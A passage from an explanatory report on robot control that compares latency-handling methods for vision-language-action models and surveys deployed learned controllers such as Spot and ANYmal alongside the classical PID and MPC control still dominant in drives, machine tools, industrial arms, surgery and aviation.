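A2C2 also did best in Kinetix, a set of fast two-dimensional physics puzzles where the models had only about 310,000 weights, but the other methods ranked differently than on LIBERO. At a delay of 8 steps, A2C2 solved over 90% of the puzzles, while the naive method solved fewer than 40%. Real-time chunking in training did nearly as well at long delays as at short ones, unlike on LIBERO. A plausible reason for A2C2's lead in both tests is that its small network reads every new observation, which should help it cope with an old plan. The order of the other methods seems to depend on the task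 and the length of the chunk.

A delay of 20 steps is also extreme for LIBERO, where each step lasts 50 milliseconds. Xu and colleagues measured 191 milliseconds for SmolVLA on the Jetson, or 3 whole steps, and 66 milliseconds after compiling it, or 1 whole step. Agouzoul's older graphics card took 405 milliseconds, or 8 whole steps. Agouzoul also lists delays in steps for π0, but for a 50 Hz loop, where 13 steps last about 270 milliseconds, compared with 650 in LIBERO.

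### Failures that delay does not cause

SmolVLA still failed in 39% of its attempts under the naive method when there was no delay, so faster computers cannot fix those failures.

Some of them probably come from how rarely the robot used new predictions from the model. In Agouzoul's main tests, the robot executed all 50 actions in a chunk before using the next chunk, so it moved for 2.5 seconds based on a single observation. Tang and colleagues used only 5 actions from each chunk, and SmolVLA succeeded at 79% of LIBERO tasks with no delay. A2C2's lead of about 9 points over the naive method at zero delay also fits this explanation, because A2C2 corrects every action.

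The choice of model also affects success. In Tang and colleagues' tests, π0.5 had a success rate of 96.8% with no delay and 94.6% with VLASH and a delay of 3 steps (150 milliseconds). VLASH probably had the true future positions here too, because Agouzoul's set-up follows that of Tang and colleagues. Replacing SmolVLA with π0.5 raised the success rate on these tasks by about 18 percentage points, while the delay lowered it by about 2.

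Physical robots do worse than these simulated ones even when nothing in the scene moves by itself. Wang and colleagues had their Franka arm pick up objects and put them on a plate or in a bowl, and gave it partial credit for each stage it completed. The hardest task included a Rubik's cube only a centimetre narrower than the open gripper. They tested each method 30 times on each task.

| Method | Easy task | Medium task | Hard task |
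|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing between chunks | 81% | 72% | 67% |
| Naive switching | 83% | 83% | 46% |
| Real-time chunking at inference | 82% | 85% | 75% |
| Wang and colleagues' own method | 90% | 94% | 81% |

Their method resembles real-time chunking in training, because it also trains the model on only the later part of each chunk. It scored 9 to 22 percentage points higher than pausing, so handling the delay well helps even when objects are still. Naive switching did worse than pausing on the hard task, where an error of a few millimetres matters. The best method still missed about a fifth of the available credit on that task, and these trials cannot show how much of that shortfall came from the remaining delay and how much from poor perception or imprecise grasping.

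For slow tasks with still objects, latency is one of several causes of failure, and engineers can remove much of its effect. It also cannot explain much of the history. RT-2, one of the first VLAs, dates from 2023, so slow VLAs cannot be why learned control of movement was rare before then. The networks that researchers trained for that job in earlier years were usually small enough to run quickly.

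### Moving objects

Delay matters much more when the object is moving. Tang and colleagues ran π0.5 on a laptop with a powerful graphics card and had it return single table tennis serves from a person. With VLASH, the robot hit 11 of 20 balls. It hit none with pauses, with naive switching or with real-time chunking at inference. In a whack-a-mole game with targets that lit up, it averaged 28.8 hits a round with VLASH and 3.2 with pauses.

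Newer methods reduce the wait for the first action. A model like π0.5 normally refines all 50 actions ten times before it sends any to the robot. Lu and colleagues found that the first few actions are easier to predict than the later ones, so in FASTER the model finishes the first action after one pass and sends it while it continues to refine the rest. For π0.5 on an RTX 4090, this reduced the time to the first action only from 80 to 62 milliseconds, because the model still has to process the image and the instruction first. X-VLA spends more of its time refining actions, so its time fell further, from 114 to 45 milliseconds. In their tests, a physical table tennis robot also made better contact with the ball using FASTER than with pauses, naive switching or real-time chunking in training.

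RAVEL, published by Chen and colleagues in September 2026, generates actions without waiting for the image processing. It keeps a queue of partly refined actions, with the next one almost finished and the last one pure noise. At every control step, the model refines the whole queue once, releases the first action and adds a new one at the end. The slow part of the model, which interprets the image and the instruction, runs separately and updates its results when it can, while a small network supplies features from the current image. Refining the queue this way cut the time to the first action for π0.5 from 273 to 93 milliseconds.

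Chen and colleagues tested RAVEL on simulated tasks in which the robot must grasp a moving object and the simulation keeps running while the model computes. They used DynamicVLA, a model other researchers had designed for such tasks. With its own asynchronous method, DynamicVLA succeeded in 35.5% of 1,800 attempts. RAVEL raised this to 44.1%, and to 46.9% with the small network for current images. Reacting faster clearly helped, but the robot still failed more than half the time.

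Small networks remain well ahead on tasks that need fast reactions. Ace, the table tennis robot that beat professionals, reacts in 20 milliseconds. A vision-language-action (VLA) model can follow instructions for many different tasks, which Ace cannot, but for now it reacts more slowly.

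## Learned controllers that have reached deployment

Boston Dynamics and the Swiss company ANYbotics sell four-legged robots that walk with the help of a neural network. Customers use them in factories, mines and steelworks, so they are the best evidence that learned models can meet the deadlines of robot control. Neural networks have also run faster control loops on a humanoid and in a fusion experiment, but only in demonstrations.

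| Machine | Status | What the network outputs | Rate | Classical control beneath it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot, a four-legged inspection robot | Product | Choices that guide a model-based walking controller | Not stated | MPC and joint control |
| ANYmal, a four-legged inspection robot | Product | Joint targets | 50 Hz in the maker's benchmark | Joint control |
| Figure's humanoid with Helix 02 | Demonstration | Commands for every joint | 1 kHz | Motor current control |
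| Swift, a racing drone | Demonstration | Total thrust and turning rates | 100 Hz | PID control of the turning rates |
| TCV, a fusion experiment | Experiment | Voltages for 19 magnet coils | 10 kHz | The coils' power supplies |

### Spot

Spot is a walking robot about the size of a large dog, and customers have more than 1,500 of them, according to Boston Dynamics' product page, *Spot*. Its original walking controller was entirely classical. A walking robot has to choose where and when to place each foot as well as how hard to push, and the best choice differs between a staircase and a wet floor. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that Spot computed dozens of MPC solutions at once, in less than a millisecond, each for a different pattern of steps. The robot then followed the solution that a scoring function ranked highest.

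Robots with this controller averaged hundreds of hours between falls, but Boston Dynamics saw two drawbacks. Running so many MPC calculations in parallel took time, energy and a lot of the onboard computer's capacity. The scoring function was also hard to extend. At one customer's site, for example, Spot has to step over the rim of a container for spilled liquid, where the floor may be greasy. Engineers could adjust the scores for such a case, but each adjustment might make the robot worse at something it already did well.

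In release 4.0 of Spot's software, Boston Dynamics added a network trained by reinforcement learning. The network handles the part of the problem that engineers found hardest to program, and the existing model-based controller still handles the part it does well. Spot therefore no longer needs to run many model predictive control (MPC) calculations in parallel. Those calculations took more computation than the network does, so adding the network reduced the controller's total computation.

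Boston Dynamics trained the network on more than a million simulations that randomly varied stair dimensions, ground roughness and friction. The reward favoured following navigation commands without falling or bumping into things. Engineers then compared the new controller with the old one in simulated scenarios of increasing difficulty, such as increasingly slippery floors. They also checked that the new one was no worse in hundreds of scenarios the old one already handled.

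The next test used real robots. Boston Dynamics keeps a fleet of Spots walking day and night, indoors and outdoors, on stairs and in simulated bad weather. Together they walk over 2,000 hours a week, equivalent to about twelve robots walking nonstop. The fleet has to be this large because falls are rare. If a robot falls once every 200 hours, one robot could easily walk for a week without falling, while the fleet would have about ten falls. Engineers recreate those falls in simulation where they can, then use them to retrain the network or to test later versions. Boston Dynamics releases a new controller to customers only after thousands of hours of this testing.

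According to Boston Dynamics, Spot is now less likely to fall, even on very slick or irregular surfaces, but the company doesn't say by how much. GretAi's *Boston Dynamics Releases Updated Spot Variant for Research Purposes* (2024), a repost of a news item about a talk by the company's chief technology officer, puts the rate at one fall every 50 kilometres. At Spot's normal top speed of 1.6 metres a second, 50 kilometres takes less than nine hours, so the earlier figure of "hundreds of hours" probably includes a lot of time spent standing still and should not be compared with this one. At one fall per 50 kilometres, a fleet that covers nearly 40,000 kilometres every three months would fall roughly 800 times in that period. Customers evidently accept this, since a fallen Spot can usually right itself.

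Existing customers received the learned controller in a software update, so they did not have to replace their robots to get it.

Boston Dynamics acknowledges that a network working through MPC largely inherits the limits of the MPC model. In research, the company has paired a network with a different model-based controller that does not assume a regular gait, and a robot using this combination can climb boxes more than 70 centimetres high.

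### ANYmal

ANYmal began as a research robot at ETH Zurich. In 2019 Jemin Hwangbo, Joonho Lee and colleagues there published *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, which describes a neural network trained entirely in simulation to control the robot's walking. The network took about 25 microseconds on one thread of an ordinary processor to compute new joint targets, which the robot needed every 5 milliseconds, so the computation used about half a percent of that thread's time.

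The researchers found the motors harder to model than the real-time deadline was to meet. ANYmal's joints contain springs, gears and electronics, so their response to a command is hard to describe with equations. The ETH group recorded how the real joints behaved, trained a second network to imitate them and put that network into the simulator. ANYbotics, the company that grew out of this research, still uses learned models of its motors, as its chief executive Péter Fankhauser explains in Inside Unmanned Systems' *From Robot to Colleague*.

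ANYbotics turned to learned walking because its classical walking was not good enough. The Swiss National Science Foundation article *Robot dog ANYmal gains momentum* reports that the company's first commercial robot came out in 2019 and fell short of its performance requirements. Fankhauser says its locomotion lagged behind that of competitors such as Boston Dynamics. In 2020, Marco Hutter's laboratory at ETH Zurich introduced simulation software that cut training from days or weeks to a few hours, and ANYbotics was the first company to use it.

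This account suggests that learned leg control may have reached customers before Spot's 2024 update. If ANYbotics shipped learned walking soon after 2020, the gap between the research and the first product was perhaps one or two years instead of five. The exact gap is uncertain because the SNSF article gives a date for the training tool but not for the first customer robot that benefited from it.

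ANYbotics calls its learned walking software Trekker. The company's *Superior Robot Mobility* says Trekker makes walking in difficult places far more robust than controllers that optimise each movement as they go do, but it gives no measurements. According to the SNSF, about 200 ANYmal robots are in use at companies including BP and the Finnish steelmaker Outokumpu. They patrol industrial sites around the clock, reading gauges and looking for faults.

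A newer model, ANYmal X, can work where flammable gas might be present. Dotson (2026), in *ANYbotics begins delivery of legged inspection robot built for explosive atmospheres*, reports that the first deliveries went to the energy company Equinor and the chemical company DSM-Firmenich in October 2026. MarineLink's *ANYbotics Delivers Explosion-Protected Inspection Robots for Offshore Energy* (2026) reports that BP, Shell and others had already tried the technology on hundreds of inspection missions. The robot meets the explosion-protection standards ATEX and IECEx, which cover sparks and hot surfaces but not whether a learned controller walks safely.

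The best published evidence on how well ANYbotics' controllers walk comes from its own engineers. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues, 2026) addresses rare failures that may not show up in average scores. A robot may cross most terrain perfectly but occasionally hit its shin on a stair or lose its balance. Simulated training usually moves a robot to harder terrain as it improves, which doesn't necessarily give it more practice with the situations that cause these failures.

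Their remedy is a second network that estimates, from the state of the simulated robot, how much tilting, leg-folding and shin or thigh contact lies ahead. The training software then more often chooses terrain and disturbances for which the network predicts more of these problems. The engineers discard the second network after training, so it adds no computation on the robot.

In tests on real staircases, the robot with the standard training hit its shins in 33 of 50 trips up and down, and it got stuck once. With the new training, it had no shin collisions and completed all 50 trips. The reduction in collisions is far too large to be chance. The completion counts are much weaker evidence, because a robot that failed one trip in 20 would still have an 8% chance of completing 50 in a row.

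In a second test, the results depended heavily on what engineers chose to count. Robots crossed a free-standing step 25 centimetres high, 300 times for each training method. With the new method, a shin hit the step in about 11 of every 100 crossings, compared with 29 for a method that favours terrain where the robot is learning fastest. But foot scuffs doubled, from about 14 to 29 per 100 crossings. The predicted trouble included shin contacts but not foot contacts, and some of the contact apparently moved from the shin to the foot.

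Ovinnikov and colleagues write that the last step towards near-perfect reliability is getting harder. They changed only the training to get closer to it.

### The common recipe

In most learned walking controllers, a network sets a target for each joint, usually about 50 times a second, and a PD loop running at a higher rate moves the joints towards those targets. Engineers train the network in a simulator that randomly varies the robot and its surroundings.

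*High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (Miller, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that completely replaces Spot's normal walking software, unlike the hybrid that customers have. The experimental controller runs on hardware from a kit for researchers.

They first made the simulated Spot resemble the real one. Commands took about 5 milliseconds to reach the motors and be confirmed, so they delayed every simulated command by that amount. They could not measure joint friction and some motor limits directly, so they ran the same movements on the robot and in the simulator and had a program adjust the simulator's values for these until the two sets of data matched closely.

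Next they randomly varied the simulation. The simulated robot might weigh up to 2.5 kilograms more or less than the real one, walk on slippery or rough ground, or get pushed from the side. A network that can keep the robot walking under all these conditions is more likely to make the real robot walk, since nobody knows the real robot's exact conditions.

Every 20 milliseconds, the network receives 48 numbers. They describe the body's speed and rotation, the direction of gravity, the operator's command, the angle and speed of each of the 12 joints, and the network's own previous output. It returns one number, *a*, for each joint. The PD loop turns that into a torque:

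torque = 60·(0.2*a* + *q₀* − *q*) − 1.5·*v*

Here *q₀* is the joint's angle in a normal standing posture, *q* is its measured angle and *v* is its speed. Angles are in radians and torques in newton metres. The first term acts as a spring and the second as a damper.

Suppose a joint is at rest in its standing posture and the network outputs 1. The target moves by 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, and the torque jumps to 12 newton metres. By the time the joint has gone halfway, it might be turning at 2 radians a second. The spring term has then fallen to 6 newton metres and damping subtracts 3, leaving a torque of 3 newton metres. In the simulator, the PD loop recalculates the torque four times for each network output. On real robots, the motor electronics often do this much faster. *Deployment Ready RL*, a talk from the humanoid robot maker Humanoid, gives rates of thousands to tens of thousands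 of updates a second for the PD loop and about 50 for the network.

The same formula lets the network control force, because the spring term keeps pushing when the ground stops a leg short of its target. A target 0.2 radians beyond the point where the joint stops produces a steady torque of 12 newton metres. So when a foot lands earlier than expected, the leg immediately behaves like a spring, and the network can correct the posture at its next update.

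A controller that updates its targets at 50 Hz is fast enough for walking. Holding each target for 20 milliseconds adds an average delay of 10 milliseconds, and communication adds about 5, for a total of about 15. In theory, PD control can keep a pendulum half a metre tall, roughly the height of Spot's body, upright with a delay of up to 320 milliseconds. The 15 milliseconds is a small part of that limit, even after allowing a generous margin for sensors, motors and errors in the model.

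With this controller, Spot ran at 5.2 metres a second on a running track, more than three times the standard controller's top speed. An earlier version, trained without the fitted friction and motor limits, reached 3.8 metres a second. Apart from small changes to the reward, the improvement came from a more accurate simulator. The network still ran at 50 Hz, so the sim-to-real gap, rather than the control rate, had been limiting the robot's speed. But this was a demonstration, and a manufacturer has good reasons to keep a customer's robot well below its maximum speed.

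The recipe depends on a lot of practice. In ANYbotics' benchmark, 8,192 simulated robots each walk for 24 minutes, which adds up to about four and a half months. NVIDIA's *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* reports simulating Spot at 85,000 to 95,000 frames a second during training. At that speed, simulating four and a half months at 50 Hz takes less than two hours. The recipe suits walking better than handling objects, largely because a simulator can reproduce feet on the ground more accurately than fingers on a cup.

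### Humanoids

Figure's Helix 02, introduced in 2026, departs from the recipe by also using a learned network in the 1 kHz layer. This network has 10 million weights and turns the position and movement of the whole body into commands for every joint.

The 200 Hz network above it also uses palm cameras, which help when the hand blocks the head camera's view of an object, and fingertip sensors that can detect a force of three grams. The slower language model gives this network goals such as "Walk to the dishwasher and open it".

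Figure trained the 1 kHz network on more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement, adapted to the robot's joints. The network learned to reproduce the movements by controlling more than 200,000 simulated robots under varied conditions. Because it learned by reproducing recorded movements, Figure did not have to design a separate reward for walking, turning, crouching and reaching. According to the company, the network replaced 109,504 lines of C++ code.

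That number roughly indicates how much engineering went into the old controller, but it doesn't show that the new one is more reliable. Engineers can often trace a fault in C++ code to particular lines, but nobody can do the same with 10 million weights.

In Figure's main demonstration, the robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in four minutes, performing 61 actions without help. It closes a drawer with its hip when its hands are full. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that the dishes were plastic and that there is no data on errors or on how many attempts the filming took. The four minutes contain about 240,000 cycles of the 1 kHz loop, so the demonstration is good evidence that a network of this size can keep up, but weak evidence about how often the robot falls or drops something.

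Other humanoid results from 2026 are also demonstrations. *SOLO* (2026) describes a humanoid that walked 1.5 kilometres outdoors over stairs, slopes and grass without a reset or physical help. A person steered with a joystick, and a neural network turned that command, recent depth images and the robot's own movements into targets for 25 joints. The walk is impressive but is weak evidence of reliability, because a robot that fell every 500 metres on average would still have a one in 20 chance of finishing it.

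*ReLoco* (2026) describes a single network that made the humanoid Tiangong 3.0 walk, run and get up after falling, with no separate controller for falls. The robot stayed up in five of 47 attempts to make it fall, and in 34 it fell and got up by itself. In the other eight, the hardware protection cut in immediately, so the network had no chance to recover. The robot also walked outdoors for a total of about ten minutes without falling.

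The method used for four-legged robots also works for humanoids with few changes. *SafeGuard ASF* (2026), a research system for industrial safety patrols, uses the Unitree G1, a small humanoid from China. Its walking network runs at 50 Hz and has three hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, or roughly 200,000 weights. The developers trained it with 4,096 simulated robots, then tested it in a second simulator before running it on a real robot. The second simulator can expose a controller that exploits a quirk of the first.

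It is harder to establish what controls the humanoids already in paid work. Agility Robotics' Digit has carried boxes in a warehouse in Georgia, USA, since 2024. In 2025 Agility described a learned whole-body controller for Digit with fewer than a million weights, but this doesn't establish that the warehouse robots use it. Boston Dynamics began a joint programme on reinforcement learning for its Atlas humanoid in February 2025 (*Partnership will focus on using reinforcement learning*, 2025), but that was a research agreement, not a deployment. Spot and ANYmal therefore remain much firmer examples of deployed learned controllers than any humanoid.

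### A racing drone and a fusion experiment

Two older results show that learned controllers could meet severe deadlines before most of these products and demonstrations existed.

*Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Elia Kaufmann and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone built at the University of Zurich that won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Every 10 milliseconds, a network with two layers of 128 units set the drone's total thrust and its rate of turn about each axis. A conventional PID loop converted these into motor commands. The drone reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for expert pilots.

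Late commands do not seem to have been Swift's main weakness. It lost ten races, four by colliding with the other drone, four by hitting a gate, and two by being slower. It had practised on one track and had not been trained to recover after a crash, which human pilots sometimes manage to do.

In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions in a race in Abu Dhabi, though still on a prepared course. It flew with a single camera, and its network commanded the motors directly, without the PID loop that Swift had used.

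The fastest loop in the table is at TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnets to hold an extremely hot gas, or plasma, in place. Stretching the plasma vertically improves its performance but also makes it unstable, so the magnets have to correct its position constantly. Engineers had traditionally designed separate controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape.

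In *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Jonas Degrave, Federico Felici and colleagues replaced the separate controllers normally used for a tokamak's plasma with a single neural network. Every tenth of a millisecond, it took in 92 measurements and set the voltages of 19 magnet coils. It held the plasma in several shapes, and in one experiment it controlled two plasmas at once. To meet the tenth-of-a-millisecond deadline, the researchers kept this network small. A larger network estimated how good each action was, but it was used only in training and didn't have to run on the machine.

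The experiment was a limited test of reliability. A classical controller created the plasma before the learned controller took over, and each run lasted at most a few seconds, or tens of thousands of control cycles. A failure would end the run, but nobody would be near the plasma to be hurt.

Google DeepMind and the Lausanne researchers published an improved version of their learned controller in 2023, which made the plasma's shape up to 65% more accurate and cut training time by at least a factor of three. In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company building a larger tokamak. The work after 2022 was therefore mostly about accuracy, training time and adapting the method to another machine, and the 10 kHz deadline was no longer the obstacle.

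### What the cases share

The networks whose sizes are known are small, from a few tens of thousands of weights in Swift to 10 million in Helix 02's fastest network. Many also take a few dozen or a few hundred sensor values as input, although some robots add depth images to detect stairs and obstacles.

These controllers all learned mainly in simulation, where a fall does no damage. Most also leave the fastest corrections to a classical loop. That division is convenient, but Helix 02, the Delft drone and TCV show that engineers can give a network more of the fast control.

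None of these cases depended on a proof that the network would never miss a deadline. That proof matters less when occasional failure is acceptable. A controller running at 50 Hz issues 18 million commands in 100 hours. If one in 18 million came late enough to knock the robot over, late commands would cause a fall every 100 hours. That would be serious for Spot, which already managed hundreds of hours between falls, but engineers can measure such a fault on a test fleet and reduce it. Most late commands would do no harm. A machine that could injure someone by falling has to meet a stricter standard, and the safety standards for balancing robots are still being developed.

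Both companies with a product turned to learning at least partly because their classical controllers were hard to improve. Computing speed mattered to ANYbotics mainly in the computers that ran the simulations.

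## Where classical control still dominates

Makers of motor drives, machine tools and welding robots have had less reason than Boston Dynamics and ANYbotics to adopt learning, because classical control already moves these machines about as precisely as customers need. A failure in a surgical robot or an airliner could kill someone, so a new controller there would also need much stronger evidence of safety.

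The figures below are typical values, and individual machines differ.

| Machine | Usual control rate | Precision needed | Usual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servo drive, which powers and controls a motor | 4 to 16 kHz for motor current | a few per cent of the torque | PI control (PID without the rate-of-change term) |
| Machine tool | about 1 kHz for position | a few micrometres | a programmed path and PID-type loops |
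| Arm that welds, paints or assembles | about 1 kHz for the joints | 0.02 to 0.1 mm between repetitions | a model of the arm and PID-type loops |
| Surgical robot | 1 kHz or more for the joints | about 1 mm, with the surgeon correcting by eye | PID-type loops that follow the surgeon's hands |
| Airliner | tens of Hz to about 100 Hz | within 20 metres of the set altitude in cruise | PID with constants that change with flight conditions |

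### What control engineers use

Nobody has counted the world's controllers by type, so the best evidence comes from surveys of engineers. In 2018 the International Federation of Automatic Control asked its industry committee which methods had a high impact in practice. Of the 66 people who answered, 91% chose PID and 62% chose MPC (Samad, Bauer and colleagues, 2020, *Industry Engagement with Control Research*). Only 24% chose "intelligent control", a label that usually covers neural networks and fuzzy logic, but 59% expected it to have a high impact in the future.

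This is a survey of opinion, and it predates most of the learned controllers now in use. About half of the respondents had a background in process industries such as refining and chemicals, and robotics was not among the three largest groups.

PID is the usual choice in chemical plants because most processes stay close to a steady state, where a simple linear approximation works, according to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025). The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) notes that engineers can usually install PID without a model of the process and tune it by well-established rules. MPC has been standard in several industries since the 1980s, but it often sets the target values for PID loops instead of replacing them. Most learned robot controllers have also been added on top of a classical loop.

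Direct comparisons between methods need care. *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* (2025) compares PID, MPC and machine-learning controllers. MPC that accounted for the machine's limits did best. PID has only three constants to tune, and it also did well once it had a correction that stops the accumulated error from growing while the actuator is at its limit.

*Leveling the Playing Field* (2025) finds bias in many of the studies where reinforcement learning beat classical control of quadrotors. Researchers had often given only the learned controller the exact objective, representative data for tuning, or advance knowledge of the path, and each of these advantages could change the result.

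### Motor current

A servo drive controls current by changing the voltage across the motor's windings. The physics is well known:

voltage = R·*i* + L·(rate of change of *i*) + E

Here *i* is the current, R is the resistance of the winding, and L is its inductance, or how strongly it opposes a change in current. E is the voltage the motor generates by turning. The data sheet gives R and L, and E is proportional to the motor's speed, which the drive measures.

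To tune a PI controller for this loop, an engineer chooses the current's response speed, expressed as an angular frequency ω, and sets the two constants to K₁ = L·ω and K₂ = R·ω. The current then approaches its target along a smooth curve and takes 2.2/ω seconds to get from 10% to 90% of the way.

Suppose a motor has a resistance of 1 ohm and an inductance of 5 millihenries. If the engineer wants a response of 500 Hz, ω is about 3,140, K₁ is about 16 volts per ampere, K₂ is about 3,140 volts per ampere-second, and the rise takes 0.7 milliseconds. Siemens (2011) gives 0.5 to 0.7 milliseconds for torque control in its servo drives, which compute a new command every 125 microseconds.

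The engineer can also calculate the stability margin before switching on the motor. Without delay, this loop has a phase margin of 90 degrees. If each command takes effect one cycle after the measurement and then holds for another cycle, the average delay is 0.19 milliseconds, which reduces the margin by 34 degrees to 56. If the inductance were 20% below the data sheet value, the margin would still be about 48 degrees.

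Faults are fairly easy to trace with a classical controller because each of its terms has a known purpose. When a motor's copper windings warm by 100°C, their resistance rises by about 39%, and the accumulated-error term supplies the extra voltage needed. If that term is unusually large for the current and speed, the technician knows to look for a hot winding or a bad connection.

A learned controller could improve the current loop very little. Even if it eliminated the entire rise time, it would save 0.7 milliseconds, which is less than one cycle of the position control above that loop. Siemens lists those cycles at one or two milliseconds for its servo drives. Speed alone would not rule out a network, since the smallest ones that Cao and colleagues ran on a cheap microcontroller took 10 microseconds, and the plasma controller at TCV ran at 10 kHz. But a larger network would need a faster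 chip in every drive, and customers would hardly notice the improvement.

### Machine tools and repetitive arms

Machine tools need particularly precise timing. If a cutting tool moves at 100 millimetres a second and a position command takes effect 10 microseconds late, the tool is 1 micrometre out of place. Manufacturers therefore run the axes from a common clock. Siemens' *Closed-loop control* lists a cycle of 125 microseconds for the current and speed control of machine-tool axes and spindles.

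The commands are easy to compute because the program for each part specifies the tool's path in advance. The controller can work out the speed and acceleration that each axis will need and supply them before any error appears. If the machine makes the same part many times, it can also record its errors on one part and correct for them on the next. Control engineers have had methods for doing this without a neural network since the 1980s.

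A robot arm that repeats a weld is in a similar position, because the manufacturer knows the lengths and masses of its links and a technician enters the weight of the tool. In the product manual section *2.3 Motion Control*, ABB attributes its arms' accurate paths to a dynamic model, which predicts the torque each movement needs. The arm uses the same model to find the shortest cycle time without manual tuning.

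Suppose a welding arm returns to the same point within 0.05 millimetres, but the car panels arrive up to 1 millimetre out of place. A perfect joint controller would remove at most 0.05 millimetres of error, while a camera that located each panel could remove most of the 1 millimetre. This is one reason learned vision reached factories before learned joint control. Painting also leaves little room for learned control, since the path is fixed for each model of car. Assembly leaves more because the forces between tightly fitting parts are harder to predict.

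### Closed controllers

Even engineers with a better joint controller usually could not install it on an industrial arm, because the manufacturer's joint control runs on a closed computer. Customers can send outside commands only through an interface, which is often an optional extra. Intrinsic, a robot software company, tells its users that they must specifically order ABB's interface. FANUC's *System Requirements* lists two software options that customers need, sold separately or as a package.

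The table below draws on ABB's *Application manual Externally Guided Motion* (2022), Franka Robotics' *libfranka*, FANUC and a troubleshooting guide for a KUKA driver. The UR5 measurements come from *Potential gains of communication-compute-control co-design based performance optimization methods in cyber-physical systems* (2025), and the FANUC CRX figures come from *ros2_fanuc_interface* by Franceschi, Faroni and colleagues (2025).

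| Robot and interface | Time between commands | Delay | Response to late or abrupt commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm | 1 ms | the reply is due within the same cycle | stops after 20 missed commands in a row, or when a command breaks its limits |
| FANUC, Stream Motion | 1 ms | not stated | can fault |
| Universal Robots UR5 | 2 ms | about 6 ms there and back | not stated |
| ABB, Externally Guided Motion | 4 ms | 10–20 ms | follows faulty positions too |
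| KUKA, Robot Sensor Interface | 4 ms | not stated | disconnects after 100 late replies, by default |
| FANUC CRX, Ethernet/IP | about 42 ms | about 310 ms | not stated |

With the 310-millisecond delay in the last row and a phase margin of 30 degrees, an outside controller could correct only very slow motions, below about 0.27 Hz. Franceschi and colleagues tried to control the arm's contact force through this interface, and the delay made their controller unstable. That controller was classical, so the interface obstructs classical control as much as it obstructs learning.

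Some delays have even less to do with the network connection. *Location-Independent Robot-Assisted Finishing Using Digital Twins and Extended Reality* (2026) describes a robot cell in which a command and its reply take 563 milliseconds on average. Most of that delay comes from the program on the robot's controller, which checks for new commands only at intervals. An operator has to make one move, wait for the result and then make the next.

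Fast interfaces cause a different problem by magnifying tiny errors. A Franka arm calculates speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) from the positions it receives, and stops if any of them is too high. Each calculation divides a change by a thousandth of a second, which multiplies any error in that change by a thousand. Langella, Risi and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping the Franka Emika Panda alive*, calculate what happens when a joint turns at 1 radian a second and the computer takes one position from the planned path 4 microseconds too early or too late. The position is wrong by 4 millionths of a radian, but the apparent jerk exceeds the limit of every joint.

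Langella and colleagues also found that the manufacturer's ROS 2 software left 5.91% of the arm's cycles without a new command, even though it was only passing on positions and not running a network. The software waited for both the computer's clock and the robot's, and the two drifted apart. They moved communication into a separate thread that follows only the robot's clock, which reduced the share to 0.41%. They also changed how the software generates positions to prevent the jerk errors. Their version works on standard Linux, without the real-time changes.

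Franka Robotics allows about 300 microseconds for the user's calculation, so a small neural network could run within these limits if the communication is set up properly.

The barrier is also getting lower. FANUC now publishes its own ROS 2 driver, accepts outside commands every millisecond and lets customers run Python programs on its newest controller. FANUC's *Overview* says the driver copes with missed commands and smooths those that exceed the robot's limits, although its troubleshooting page still warns that a busy computer can miss a deadline and cause a fault. But FANUC's fast interface accepts positions, as ABB's does, so customers can use it to replace the part of the system that chooses where the arm goes, while the manufacturer's control loops still move the joints.

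These limits are real timing constraints, but they come from what manufacturers choose to sell and are weak evidence of how fast a neural network can run.

### Surgery and flight

With most surgical robots, the surgeon decides how the robot moves. On Intuitive's da Vinci, the most widely used, the surgeon moves a pair of hand controls, and the instruments reproduce the movement inside the patient, scaled down and with tremor filtered out. Public evidence on how the joints are controlled comes mainly from a research kit that universities build from retired da Vinci arms. The kit uses PID control at 1 kHz or more. A learned joint controller would offer little, because the surgeon sees the instrument and corrects small errors.

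Learning is more useful for choosing the movements. In 2025 researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot trained by imitation had clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight pig gallbladders without human help. The organs were outside the body, so the robot did not have to deal with bleeding or breathing. Using such a system on patients would require convincing evidence that it is safe in cases not covered by its training. Timing is a smaller problem, since a surgical robot can usually pause.

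According to Samad and colleagues, airliners also use PID loops, with constants that change with flight conditions such as speed and altitude. They attribute this at least partly to certification, which requires testing that can take longer than designing the controller. Computing speed is not the obstacle to using learned controllers. NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with neural networks in its flight control system in the 2000s, and the learned controller of the racing drone Swift ran at 100 Hz.

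The demand for proof has also held back model predictive control (MPC) in airliners. Samad and colleagues contrast airliners with refineries and paper mills, where MPC runs routinely. The demand affects new controllers of every kind, not only neural networks. Airliners also fly well under their present controllers in normal conditions, so manufacturers have little reason to take on years of extra testing.

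### Learned corrections

Learning is entering these fields mostly as an addition to classical control. In residual reinforcement learning, a classical controller computes a command and a network adds a correction to it.

In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Visual Servo Control with Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Nobar, Rupenyan and colleagues (2026) used this method to make a Franka arm follow an object on a conveyor belt. A PI controller turned the position error into joint speeds, and a network trained entirely in simulation adjusted them. They designed the PI controller for a phase margin of about 60 degrees and a gain margin above 6 decibels, so its response could double in strength without making the loop unstable. These margins do not cover the network's correction.

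| Belt speed | Average error with PI alone | With the learned correction |
|---|---|---|
| 27.9 mm/s | 1.1 mm | 0.7 mm |
| 34.9 mm/s | 1.2 mm | 0.3 mm |
| 41.9 mm/s | 1.4 mm | 0.4 mm |

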